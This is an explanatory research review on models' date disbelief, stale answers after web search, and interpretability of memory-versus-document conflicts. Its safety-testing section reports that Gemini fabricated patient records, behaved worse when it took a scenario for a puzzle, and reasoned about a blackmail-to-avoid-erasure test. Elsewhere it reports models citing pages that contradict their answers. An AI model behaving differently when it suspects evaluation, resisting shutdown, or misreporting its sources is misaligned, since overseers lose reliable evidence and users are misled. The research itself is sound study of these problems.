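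These two models differed in their pretraining, their fine-tuning prompts and the responses to those prompts. To separate the effects of these differences, the team took the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash and fine-tuned it several times on the same 10,000 prompts, drawn at random from Olmo's fine-tuning data. Each run used responses from a different source. One used Olmo's original responses, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had generated. The others used responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

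Date disbelief persisted when the model was trained on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it was trained on Olmo's original responses. Both runs used the same pretrained model and prompts, so the responses caused the difference. With Kimi and GLM as well, the trained model's rate of disbelief broadly followed that of the model that wrote the responses, but was always lower. When the team mixed Gemini and Olmo responses at random, date disbelief rose smoothly with Gemini's share.

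The team then narrowed the 10,000 prompts to the 734 for which the Gemini or Olmo response mentioned a date. The main results for this group follow.

| Responses to the 734 date-related prompts | Responses to the other 9,266 prompts | Date disbelief after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Occurred |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Did not occur |
| None (prompts removed) | Gemini's | Almost the same as with all Gemini responses |

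Gemini's responses to about 7% of the prompts were therefore enough to produce date disbelief, and replacing those responses with Olmo's was enough to prevent it. Deleting those examples instead had almost no effect. A developer who filtered out examples mentioning dates would have removed nearly all the relevant prompts but still trained a model that doubted the date.

The most likely reason is that replacement gives the model hundreds of examples of an assistant that handles dates without suspicion, while deletion leaves it with no examples about dates. After deletion, its behaviour on dates depends on what it learned from the other 9,266 Gemini responses. Google DeepMind suggests two ways these responses could cause date disbelief. They may contain milder forms of the same doubt that the filter missed, or the model may infer from them what kind of assistant it is supposed to be, and that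 kind tends to disbelieve dates. The experiments do not distinguish between the two.

They do count against the possibility of subliminal learning, in which a model passes on traits to another through seemingly unrelated text. This happens only when both models began training from the same initial weights, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash began from different ones.

The team repeated the exercise with other groups of prompts. The largest group contained 2,327 prompts for which a response mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. Changing the responses to these prompts affected date disbelief no more than expected from the amount of data involved. This suggests that date disbelief depends mainly on how the training responses handle dates, and is not just one symptom of a general suspicion that nothing is real. But an automated rater selected the group, and its criterion matched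 nearly a quarter of ordinary prompts, so it may have been too broad to isolate real suspicion.

These are informal experiments on one pretrained model with a small fine-tuning set. They also do not establish that the problem is specific to Google's models. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post ran a quick test on two of Google's open Gemma models and on Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B. The Gemma models showed date disbelief, but not much more than Qwen did.

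### Consequences for safety testing

Developers often test a model's conduct by placing it in an invented situation where misbehaviour would be useful and watching what it does. The result is evidence about real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. A model that mistakes real search results for a simulation may also mistake a real task for one, and could then behave differently than if it believed the task was real.

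People usually expect a model to behave better if it suspects a test. Some evidence from Anthropic's Claude Opus supports this: the model misbehaved less when it said it suspected a test, and more when researchers suppressed the suspicion inside the network. Gemini is less predictable, according to Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*. The team ran Gemini through three sets of invented situations. In one, a clinic had to pass an audit and the model could fill gaps in patient records with made-up data. A language model judged whether Gemini had acted ethically and whether its reasoning clearly treated the situation as artificial.

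On average, Gemini acted unethically almost as often when it recognised the situation as artificial as it did overall. But it did so less often than usual when it described the situation in its reasoning as a trap or a safety test, and more often when it described it as a puzzle to solve or a simulation without consequences.

Kaufman's transcripts are closer to the second pattern. Gemini described the search results as simulated, considered that 2026 might be a fictional setting, and supposed that someone was testing its ability to handle information about the future, a test of skill rather than ethics. A model that takes a safety test for a test of skill merely because of the date could do worse on it than in real use, and if it makes the same mistake during real work, it could do worse there than its developers expect.

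There is no direct evidence for either step. Google DeepMind found an association between how Gemini interpreted a situation and how it behaved, but says its results do not show that the interpretation caused the behavior. The team also did not examine dates. Kaufman made ordinary requests for information, which offered no opportunity for misconduct, and the answers were nearly always reasonable despite the suspicion in the reasoning.

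Suspicion of being tested also has causes unrelated to the date. In one of the situations, an AI system learns that an executive is about to erase it and that it could prevent this through blackmail. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the story happened to include the executive's affair, a strict deadline and a chief executive who was out of reach on a ten-hour flight, and called this a classic puzzle set-up. A model that knew the date could still notice these contrived details, so fixing date disbelief would remove only one source of suspicion.

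Testers can find out how much the date contributes by running the same situation once with a date from before the model's cutoff and once with the real date. At present, few would notice an effect. Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used evaluation tools and found that none fixes the date in the chat template by default. They also checked 16 published papers that used models whose templates insert the current date, and none stated the date used.

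## Reading search results: unopened pages and mixed old and new evidence

A model may accept today's date and search for current information but still answer from the snippets without opening a page, or rely on an outdated page over a newer one. Researchers disagree about whether finding the right page or using it is now harder.

### Answering from snippets

Walters and colleagues, who documented Luna's error about PayPal, also measured how often such errors occur. They collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest cutoff reported for any model they tested. The facts cover revised US drug labels (62), company finances (52), athletes' moves to new clubs (47), deaths (43), senior company officers (13) and reclassified chemicals (8).

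In the live setting, Luna used OpenAI's own web search. In frozen retrieval, Luna and five open models received the same saved list of ten results for each fact and could open pages from it. The researchers added the page with the right answer wherever the search engine had left it out, so no error in this setting could come from a search that missed the page.

| Model | Correct on plain questions | Searches with no page opened | Answers with a citation that contradicts them |
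|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, live search | 93.5% | 53.6% | 2.6% |
| Luna | 91.8% | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.4% | 13.4% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| gemma-4-31b | 92.0% | 64.6% | 4.9% |
| gemma-4-31b with reasoning | 89.6% | 56.5% | 6.4% |
| qwen3-8b | 85.8% | 76.0% | 9.4% |

In frozen retrieval, the models correctly answered 85.8% to 95.4% of the plain questions, such as "Which club does Bernardo Silva play for?" Luna answered only 23.3% correctly without search, so searching helped a lot even when the model opened no pages. These figures exclude abstentions.

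Still, errors were more common when models relied on snippets. Across all the frozen runs, which also included other kinds of prompt, 6.4% of answers were stale when the model opened no page (87 of 1,366), compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened (8 of 632) and 1.7% when it opened a page without citing it.

Athletes' transfers account for at least 53 of the 87 stale answers. On these, the open models gave the old club 20.2% of the time when they had read only snippets, against 2.1% (1 of 48) when they cited an opened page. The snippets help explain the difference, since they included the new club for 72% of the transfers and the old club for 70%, so for many transfers they must have included both. Opening a page would usually have shown which club was current, because a player's Wikipedia article tends to name it in the first line. For drug labels, the snippets contained the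 new information only 8% of the time and never the old, so a model that opened no pages had little evidence, but none of it supported the outdated version.

These comparisons do not prove that skipping pages causes the errors. The figures pool several models, and qwen3-8b, the least accurate, also opened the fewest pages. A snippet is often enough to answer a question. On plain questions, gemma-4-31b was about as accurate as gpt-oss-120b, although it opened no pages in 64.6% of its searches and gpt-oss-120b almost always opened at least one. How often a model skips pages also depends on the search tool. Luna skipped them in more than half of its live searches but in only a tenth of its frozen ones.

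Stale answers may be more common in ordinary use, because most prompts in these tests required a fixed final line that usually let the model say it could not verify the claim. In a test without search, adding this line lowered Luna's rate of endorsing false claims by 17.5 percentage points compared with free prose.

### Citations that contradict the answer

In the PayPal case, the article Luna cited was as outdated as its answer. More often, the cited page is current and contradicts the answer. When Walters and colleagues asked plain questions and requested sources, 27 of the 33 citations for outdated answers led to pages that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 citations for current answers.

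If a model names a player's old club but links to an article that names the new one, its answer cannot have come from that article. The model probably took the answer from memory or from another result, then added the link because the user wanted a source. Readers can find the mistake by opening the link, but they may not open it if they assume the model has already checked the article.

The same thing happened when the models reviewed short fact sheets in which one line was out of date. Citations for that line contradicted what the model said 1.4% of the time when the model caught the outdated line, and 58% of the time (53 of 91) when it didn't. When asked for sources, gpt-oss-120b failed to flag the outdated line on 29 of 44 sheets, and GLM-5.3-Flash failed to on 5 of 81.

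Asking a model which document it relied on may not help much either. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave Llama 3.1 70B sets of about nine documents on contested yes–no questions and asked which document's removal would change its decision most. Naphade then removed each document in turn to check its answer. The model was right on 26% of 200 questions, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

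### Supplying the page and repeating the question

Walters and colleagues tested whether reading the page would prevent the errors by putting it directly into the prompt. They took 50 footballers and basketball players who had changed clubs in 2026 and asked three models whether a sentence naming each player's old club was accurate. The table shows how many times each model said it was.

| What the model had | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
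|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| The list of search results | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The player's Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

gemma-4-31b and gpt-oss-20b made almost no mistakes when given the page. gemma-4-31b failed 14 times with the search list, and it had not opened a page in any of those cases. So these two models failed mostly because they didn't get to the text. The smaller qwen3-8b still endorsed the old club 8 times after receiving the page.

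Qwen3-8b did much worse with access to search than with no evidence. Without evidence it endorsed the old club only once, perhaps because it mostly rejected the claims or said it could not verify them. The search results often included snippets that named the old club, which may have led the model to agree. Search can apparently introduce a stale answer as well as a correct one.

Another possible cause is that pages of retrieved text separate the question from the answer. The researchers reran the failed fact-sheet checks with the full prompt repeated after each opened page. This corrected 41 of 157 (26.1%), with rates from 1 in 22 for gemma-4-31b to 4 in 7 for the same model with reasoning on. The paper reports no rerun without the repeated prompt, so chance may explain some of the corrections. Readings of the models' internal activity suggest that in many of the remaining failures, the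 page strengthens the new value but not enough to displace the old one.

### Old and new passages together

Even after a model opens a page, it may have to choose between that page and another that contradicts it. In *HOH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and used language models to write questions about them. They gave three open models the current passage, with or without its outdated version. Each passage carried the date of its last edit, and the prompt gave today's date and told the model to prefer the most current information.

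With one irrelevant passage also present, adding one outdated passage lowered the share of correct answers from 93.2% to 81.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, from 90.3% to 66.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 79.8% to 54.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Adding more irrelevant passages hardly affected the largest model. The models gave more wrong answers when a search found only outdated passages than when it found nothing useful, because when it found nothing useful they tended to reply that they did not know.

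Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell which passage was current. When Llama 3.1 70B judged both passages correctly, it answered 93.2% of the questions correctly. When it recognised the old passage as outdated but not the new one as current, it answered only 52.4% correctly. A model that spots the outdated passage may therefore still answer wrongly if it also doubts the new one, as models with date disbelief do.

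Filtering out old documents before the model sees them can also remove current ones. In a simulated search engine that ignored dates, the top five results included an outdated document for 88.4% of questions and a current one for 87.1%. Lowering the ranking of older documents reduced the share of questions with an outdated document to 49.5%, but it also reduced the share with a current one to 70.2%.

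The models in these tests date from 2024, and the old and new passages were nearly identical apart from the changed fact. Real web pages differ more from each other, which could make the current one easier or harder to pick out.

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used real search results instead. Six researchers spent eight months writing 254 questions for which Google returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. The hardest 111 are questions that several models, including GPT-4.1, missed on all 10 to 15 attempts. GPT-5 with search correctly answered 63.8% of the full set and 43.2% of the hardest 111.

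DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, answered 22.4% of the 254 questions correctly from memory but only 11.0% with Google results in its prompt. The loss was largest on facts that never change, where misleading pages displaced correct answers it already had and accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2%. On facts that change within a year, where it had few correct answers to lose, accuracy rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%.

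OpenAI's o3, which ran its own searches, correctly answered 39.2% of the questions about permanent facts and 17.2% of those about fast-changing ones. All the models with published breakdowns did slightly worse, or no better, when every search result was unhelpful than when some results had the right answer and others contradicted it.

### How memory can decide between two pages

When two pages disagree, a model's memory can decide the outcome, even if the model would have accepted either page alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's memory favours Alex Chriss over Enrique Lores by odds of 9 to 1, and that a page naming one of them multiplies that person's odds by 20. If the model reads only the page about Lores, the odds become 20 to 9 in his favour, a probability of 69%. If it also reads an old profile of Chriss, the two pages cancel out and the odds return to 9 to 1 for Chriss.

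Letting old and new pages cancel out like this is a mistake when their dates are known. A 2024 profile of Chriss would exist whether or not PayPal appointed someone else in 2026. It is no evidence about who runs the company now, so a model should leave Chriss's odds unchanged instead of multiplying them by 20.

This fits the earlier experiments, in which models mostly accepted a single false passage but split much more evenly between the two answers when another passage supported their memory. Jeripity Venkata groups conflicts between documents with cases in which the model's own earlier answer is in the conversation, because in both, something in the context reinforces the model's memory.

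Naphade found a similar contrast with real web pages on 1,635 contested questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. The four main models changed their initial answer 63% to 68% of the time when every document opposed it, but only 10% to 22% of the time with the full, mixed set of documents. Some of that stability is reasonable, since the mixed sets were fairly evenly balanced between documents that supported the initial answer and documents that opposed it. The pages also had no dates or addresses, so a model could not have preferred the newer ones.

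In the same study, several paraphrases of one opposing document changed answers more often (70% to 77%) than several different opposing documents did. This matters for outdated facts because many sites may have copied an old article while only one or two have reported the change.

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) examined how a model chooses between old and new statements in an agent's saved notes. For 74 of its 100 questions, the notes contained an older value and a newer one that replaced it. With all the notes in context, the model correctly answered 11 of these 74 questions and all 26 questions without a conflict. When a keyword search passed on only the most relevant 64 tokens, the model answered 19 of the 74 correctly, although both values were still present. Without any notes, it correctly answered none of the 74 and 19 of the 26. Its memory may therefore have supported the older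 values, but these counts do not show which wrong answers it gave.

There is little direct evidence that a model's memory leads it to favour the older of two genuine pages. These experiments used false passages, contested opinions or synthetic updates. The HOH and SealQA tests used real changes, but their main results do not separate questions where the model remembered the old value from those where it remembered nothing. A clean test would record each model's answer before it sees any pages, then give it one old page and one new page, and compare the models that knew the old value with those that did not.

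### Position in the prompt

A model may also favour a page because of where it appears. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, compiled 5,781 examples in which pieces of evidence in the same prompt disagree. Some have one correct answer, including 960 that involve changes over time. On those 960, GPT-5 did best, with 68.0% correct, and Llama 3.1 8B got 19.5%.

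Other examples call for a summary that covers every side. The researchers measured each document's influence by how much it raised the probability of the summary, averaged over all combinations of the other documents. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first document accounted for 69.0% of the total influence when the documents described different people or things with the same name. These examples had about three documents each, so an equal share would have been roughly a third. When the documents expressed different political or social views, the first accounted for 35.0%, compared with an equal share of about 22%. Shuffling the documents did not remove the advantage of whichever came first.

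"First" refers to the order in the prompt, not to the date. The bias favors an outdated page only if the search engine ranks it above the current one. This often happens because an old page has had years to collect links and readers. The researchers measured the bias on summaries rather than on questions about changed facts. They reduced it by adjusting the model's internal activity, which also raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on changes over time to 38.7%.

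The effect of order on factual questions is less consistent. With one current and one outdated passage, Ouyang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.1% correctly when the newer passage came first and 75.1% when it came last. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 42.1% correctly when the newer passage came first and 70.0% when it came last, so developers cannot rely on one ordering rule for every model. Pham and colleagues hid one helpful page among 12, 20 or 30 misleading ones and found that position mattered less than it had for older models, although the models they tested still often failed to identify the helpful page.

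### Finding the step that failed

A wrong answer after a search can come from a bad query, a search engine that missed the page, or a model that had the page and misused it. To tell these causes apart, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a system called TREK, described in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. They chose 144 difficult questions about fast-changing facts from three earlier collections, including 64 from SealQA. With search and high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% correctly, compared with 48.6% without search, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 64.6%, compared with 34.0%.

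For each wrong answer, TREK first checks whether the search results included the pages known to contain the answer, or other pages with the same information. If they did not, a language model judges the queries, and the error counts as a query failure if they were poor or a retrieval failure if they were reasonable.

TREK then reruns the model on the right pages alone. If the model still answers wrongly, TREK counts this as an interpretation failure. If it answers correctly, TREK runs it again with the right pages mixed in with the pages from the original search. A wrong answer now counts as distraction, since the model could use the evidence by itself but not among other pages. TREK does these reruns even when the original search missed the right pages, so one wrong answer can count as both a retrieval failure and a distraction.

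After excluding cases where the answer key or grading was wrong, the researchers found problems after retrieval (interpretation or distraction) in 88.9% of GPT-5.4's failures, and query or retrieval problems in 27.8%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Distraction was more common than interpretation problems. Human reviewers agreed closely with TREK's labels.

However, the samples are small. Based on the percentages and significance tests, the researchers appear to have analysed 18 failures by GPT-5.4 and 26 by Gemini. That is enough to show that problems after retrieval were more common in this set, but not to estimate their share precisely.

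### Which pages mislead a model

To study distraction under controlled conditions, Hu and colleagues gave models the right pages together with up to 20 misleading ones. In one example, the question is who has the most Album of the Year wins. An outdated page reports a tie that ended in February 2024. A near-miss page names Taylor Swift, who has the most wins among artists, but the question is not limited to artists. The researchers also created unreliable pages by giving old pages new dates, as some sites do to attract readers, and by putting a false answer into copies of the right page.

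The table shows accuracy for three models, none of which could search during the test.

| Pages added to the right ones | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| Outdated pages and near misses | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| These plus redated and false pages, with source addresses | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
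| The same, without source addresses | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

Outdated pages alone lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by 6.3 percentage points. A model can handle them by relying on the newest page, and nearly all the misleading pages in HOH and in SealQA's long-document test were older than the right ones. That rule fails when a near-miss page is newer than the right page or an old page has a new date. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell by 36.8 points when all the kinds of page were mixed together without source addresses.

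The number of pages seems to matter less than their type. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy stayed between 57.8% and 62.5% as the number of outdated pages rose from 5 to 20, and hardly changed with the position of the correct page. But this test used only 64 questions, so it could have missed a modest effect.

The researchers also swapped labels between pages without changing the text. Swapping the dates of the correct and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping the source addresses of the correct and unreliable pages lowered it by 23.6 points. They conclude that models judge pages by surface signals rather than by content. That seems a little harsh, because the date and publisher are among the best evidence available about whether a claim is current and reliable, and a careful person given a page with a false date would also make mistakes. Still, the larger drop shows how easily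 a trustworthy-looking address could get a false claim accepted.

The hardest settings are stress tests in which about half of the misleading pages were deliberately redated or falsified, far more than most searches would return. The unreliable pages also had invented addresses that looked obviously suspicious, so hiding the addresses removed an unusually strong clue. Two people checked 30 of the questions and could identify the right answer to each, but the researchers accept that some of the other questions may be ambiguous.

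They tried three remedies. The first ranked the pages by relevance and date before the model answered. The second had a reasoning model discard pages it judged irrelevant or unreliable. The third extracted the claim, date and source from each page and compared them. Only the second helped much, and mainly against the unreliable pages. With source addresses visible, it raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% and Qwen's from 43.1% to 59.0%. With the addresses hidden, both rose to 43.1%. On outdated pages and near misses, it made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy.

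The gain suggests that these models can judge pages better than they do by default. The result for GLM-4.7-Flash is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. With source addresses visible, filtering lowers its accuracy from 34.8% to 19.8% in the main results but raises it to 41.4% in the full results in the appendix.

### Is finding the page or using it the main problem?

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, concluded that retrieval is the main bottleneck. For 14 days in February 2026, they asked six chatbots multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC News articles in six languages, 2,100 questions in all. Accuracy ranged from 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 69.0% for GPT-4o mini. In a one-day check, accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower on average without the answer options. With search turned off, accuracy on the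 questions about US and Canadian news fell by 31 to 46 points.

Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8%, the chatbot had found nothing sufficiently relevant. In another 32.7%, it had relied on a source about the same topic that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant mariners at 7%, but chatbots found English sources that put it at 10–12%. The researchers attribute both groups, 71.5% of the errors, to retrieval. Chatbots overrode the evidence with their own reasoning or beliefs in 8.2% of the errors, and confused dates or gave outdated information in 1.8%. The researchers think the 1.8% figure is too low because such confusion can also lead a chatbot to the wrong source.

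Part of the disagreement with Hu and colleagues comes from differences in the questions. The news questions asked for a detail from a single recent article, such as a figure or a quotation. Few older versions of such a detail exist, so the main difficulty is finding that article or another that reports the same detail. Some chatbots may not have had access to the article, since the BBC restricts AI companies' use of its site. TREK's questions often require the model to combine several pages, and they concern facts that change over time, such as records and rankings, so old answers are common on the web.

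The errors also come from different models. Judging by the accuracy figures, GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, made about 650 of the 1,497 errors, and GPT-5 made about 315. TREK analysed only the two systems that did best on its questions. As a system gets better at finding pages, a larger share of its remaining errors must come from how it uses them.

The two studies also distinguish retrieval from reasoning differently. If a search returns both the right article and a similar one, and the model answers from the similar one, Suzgun and colleagues would probably count this as a retrieval problem because the model relied on the wrong source. TREK would record that the search had found the right page, and would count a distraction if the model failed again in the rerun. TREK also counts a page as found if it appeared in the results but the model never opened it. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge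 that their categories do not cleanly separate the search system from the model, since the model writes the queries and chooses the sources.

*Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a test on documents whose provisions change over time, found substantial problems of both kinds. Models answered 33.9% of the questions correctly from memory and another 37.0% only after receiving the right document. They got 29.2% wrong even with it. They also missed 17.3% of the questions when they had to retrieve the document themselves but answered them correctly when given it. Receiving the right document turned a correct answer from memory into a wrong one on 5.5% of the questions.

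For facts that have changed since a model's cutoff, TREK's questions are the closer match, because old and new answers exist side by side. The frozen-retrieval results of Walters and colleagues also support this, since their models gave outdated answers even though the right page was always in the search results. But supplying that page directly nearly eliminated errors in two of the three models tested. Those two models' errors therefore came mainly from not opening the page, rather than from failing to find it or reason about it.

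## What happens inside the network when document and memory compete

In the tests by Walters and colleagues, qwen3-8b sometimes endorsed a player's old club even when the right page was in its prompt, so failing to find or open the page cannot explain those errors. Researchers look for other causes by examining the numbers a network computes between the prompt and the answer. This requires access to the model's weights, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models, most of them small.

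### Layers, heads and the logit lens

For each token in the prompt, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, the token's internal state, and updates it in a series of layers. Pythia-1.4b, an open model from 2023, has 24 of them. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a feed-forward block, which add their outputs to the state:

state after the layer = state before it + attention output + feed-forward output.

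Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head assigns a weight to every earlier token and adds information from each in proportion to its weight. After "The capital of Poland is London", a head can carry information from "London" to a later token in this way. Feed-forward blocks process each token separately, and earlier research traced much factual recall to them. As the state for "Poland" passes through these blocks, it gains information that the model learned about Poland in training, such as its capital.

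After the last layer, the model turns the final token's state into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. Only the differences between scores matter:

P(new) / P(old) = e^(s_new − s_old).

If the new value's score is 2 higher than the old value's, the new value is about seven times as probable. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

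The logit lens applies this last conversion to the state after an earlier layer, which gives a provisional answer for that layer. Because the state is a running sum, researchers can also apply the lens to one head's output to see which answers that head makes more likely.

### Two routes to an answer

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" They paired 248 countries with one another's capitals, which made about 63,000 prompts. For each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4b, they measured how much its output raised the score of the remembered capital relative to the one in the prompt.

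They then multiplied the contribution of one head that favoured remembered capitals by −0.7, which reversed it. The share of answers naming the capital in the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share naming the remembered capital fell from 43% to 4%. Amplifying the same head raised the share of remembered answers only to about 50%, perhaps because the facts themselves come from the feed-forward blocks. The head mostly promoted geographical words, so it did not control the choice between memory and context in general. On a dataset covering other subjects, the same change produced more answers that matched neither source.

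*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a wider range of facts, in prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, continued with the false value in 96% of 10,000 cases. Two of its 144 heads, both in the last layers, supplied almost 70% of the total push towards the true value. They did this by attending to "Google" and lowering its score, not by raising the score of "Apple".

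Removing both heads cut the share of true answers from 4.1% to 0.7%. Multiplying their attention to the false value by five raised the share to about 50%. The same change to three heads in the larger Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to about 50%. In these models, the remembered answer won mainly when some heads suppressed the copied one. Ortu and colleagues caution that the logit lens can be misleading about which tokens matter, especially in early layers, but the experiments that changed the heads don't rely on it.

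In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) set the outputs of different blocks in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J to zero to see when each one matters. Removing early feed-forward blocks greatly changed the probability of the answer, while removing late ones hardly did. At the last token, the attention heads in the middle and late layers mattered most. In questions about a country's capital, these heads first brought in what the question asked for, then the country, and then the competing capitals.

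Jin and colleagues used the term "memory heads" for heads that favoured the remembered capital and "context heads" for those that favoured the capital in the prompt. Across eight models, switching off a selected group of heads raised the average use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and switching off a different group raised the average use of context from 50.3% to 88.8%. Switching off heads chosen using questions about capitals also had the intended effect on questions about languages, countries and continents, although these topics are also geographical.

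A document can also reduce recall directly. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) tested seven models that accept both text and images. Each prompt contained a false statement in text, then the name or a picture of the person, building or artwork, then a question. The models tended to give their remembered answer more often with a picture than with a name. When asked who made an artwork, Ministral-3-8B gave its remembered answer in 26% of cases with the name and 75% with the picture.

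In the smaller models, Paraselli and colleagues stopped the tokens of the name from attending to the false statement, and the remembered answer became much more probable. When they also restored the feed-forward outputs from a normal run, most of the increase disappeared. Attention to the document had therefore been weakening the feed-forward blocks' recall. With a picture, the network identifies the subject in later layers, too late for the document to prevent the recall. The gap varied widely between models, and Gemma-3-27B, one of the larger ones, showed almost none.

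### Heads that serve both routes

Later work has undermined the idea that each head belongs to one route. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared a one-sentence contradiction with a coherent passage supporting the same false answer, mainly in a small Gemma model. Removing one head raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13 when the prompt contained the single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the passage. Of the four heads whose removal most favoured the false answer in the one-sentence test, removing two had the opposite effect in the passage test.

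A head's effect depends on the state it receives from the layers below, so changing several heads at once can backfire. When the model was given a coherent false passage, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most useful head raised this to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

Specialised heads may also be less common in newer models. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced Ortu and colleagues' main results on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B but found much less specialisation in Llama 3.1 8B. The terms "memory head" and "context head" are therefore best read as describing what a head does in a given model with a given kind of prompt.

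### A single direction that sets reliance on context

If the roles of individual heads are unstable, the choice between sources may be easier to find in the internal state that the heads share. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for it using pairs of prompts with the same false statement and question but opposite instructions. One was to ignore the context, and the other was to use only the context. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow both instructions.

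They then copied attention outputs at the last token from one run of a pair into the other. Copying the outputs from layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. But the answer from the context did not become probable until after layer 24, so the earlier layers seem to encode which source to use, and later layers fetch the answer from it.

Minder and colleagues found that a single direction in the state after layer 16 could carry this choice. Let h be that state at the last token, u a direction of length 1, and c a number that the researchers choose. They replace h with

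h′ = h − (u·h)u + c·u,

which removes whatever h contained along u, puts c in its place and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. With "The capital of France is London" in the prompt and no instruction, c = 6 should make the model answer London and c = −6 should make it answer Paris. The fine-tuned model got both answers of a pair right 83% of the time with this method, compared with 95% when it received written instructions.

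The researchers found the direction in the fine-tuned model, but it also worked in the ordinary chat version, at 73%. In the base model, it failed completely with no examples in the prompt but worked well with ten. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Across versions of Llama, the model followed the two instructions better when they pushed the state further apart along this direction (correlation 0.908).

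This may explain why instructions had by far the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's experiments, although those used different models. It does not explain what a model does after an ordinary search, when it has not been told which source to use. Minder and colleagues varied the instructions but not the quality of the evidence, so their results do not show whether a reliable document moves the state further towards the context than a doubtful one. The method worked better when the model could copy its answer from the context than when it had to work it out.

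### How the old club overtakes the new one

The experiments so far used invented falsehoods. Walters and colleagues instead tested qwen3-8b, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-31b on real transfers of athletes. For each player, they wrote two prompts that began with a short fact sheet naming the old club and then asked which club the player plays for. One prompt also included the player's current Wikipedia page, which named the new club. Both ended with the start of an answer, such as "Anthony Gordon plays for", and the researchers read the two clubs' scores at that point after each layer.

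When qwen3-8b answered with the new club, that club moved ahead of the old one in the upper layers and stayed ahead. When the model failed, the new club was ahead at first in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few. The same reversal occurred in gpt-oss-20b. When gemma-4-31b failed, the old club rose first and stayed ahead throughout.

The researchers also used the logit lens to measure how adding the page changed each club's score. The table gives averages over the upper third of the layers.

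| Model | Outcome | Players | New club's score | Old club's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | Updated | 62 | +19.03 | −21.19 |
| gemma-4-31b | Failed | 9 | +5.67 | −0.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Updated | 23 | +2.34 | −2.39 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Failed | 34 | +0.92 | −0.81 |
| qwen3-8b | Updated | 40 | +9.46 | −7.39 |
| qwen3-8b | Failed | 13 | +3.42 | −2.41 |

In one successful case, adding the page about Anthony Gordon raised Barcelona's score in a late layer of qwen3-8b by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle United's by 5.96. Barcelona gained 21.55 on Newcastle, and the model answered Barcelona. Given the same prompt, gpt-oss-20b still answered Newcastle.

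Walters and colleagues say that in the failures, the page promotes the new value but does not suppress the old one enough. That fits gemma-4-31b well, since the old club's score barely changed. In the other two models, promotion was weaker in the failures too. With the logit lens, both effects shrank to between a third and two-fifths of their size in successful cases. This looks more like the page having less influence overall than a specific failure to suppress the old value. The Jacobian lens, which adjusts for how later layers usually transform the state, shows a clearer difference between the two effects. In gpt-oss-20b, for example, promotion fell by about half and suppression by more than four-fifths.

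The two changes are also hard to interpret separately. A page that happened to raise every score by the same small amount would seem to suppress the old club less, even though the probabilities would be unchanged. The gap between the two clubs' scores determines which club is more probable.

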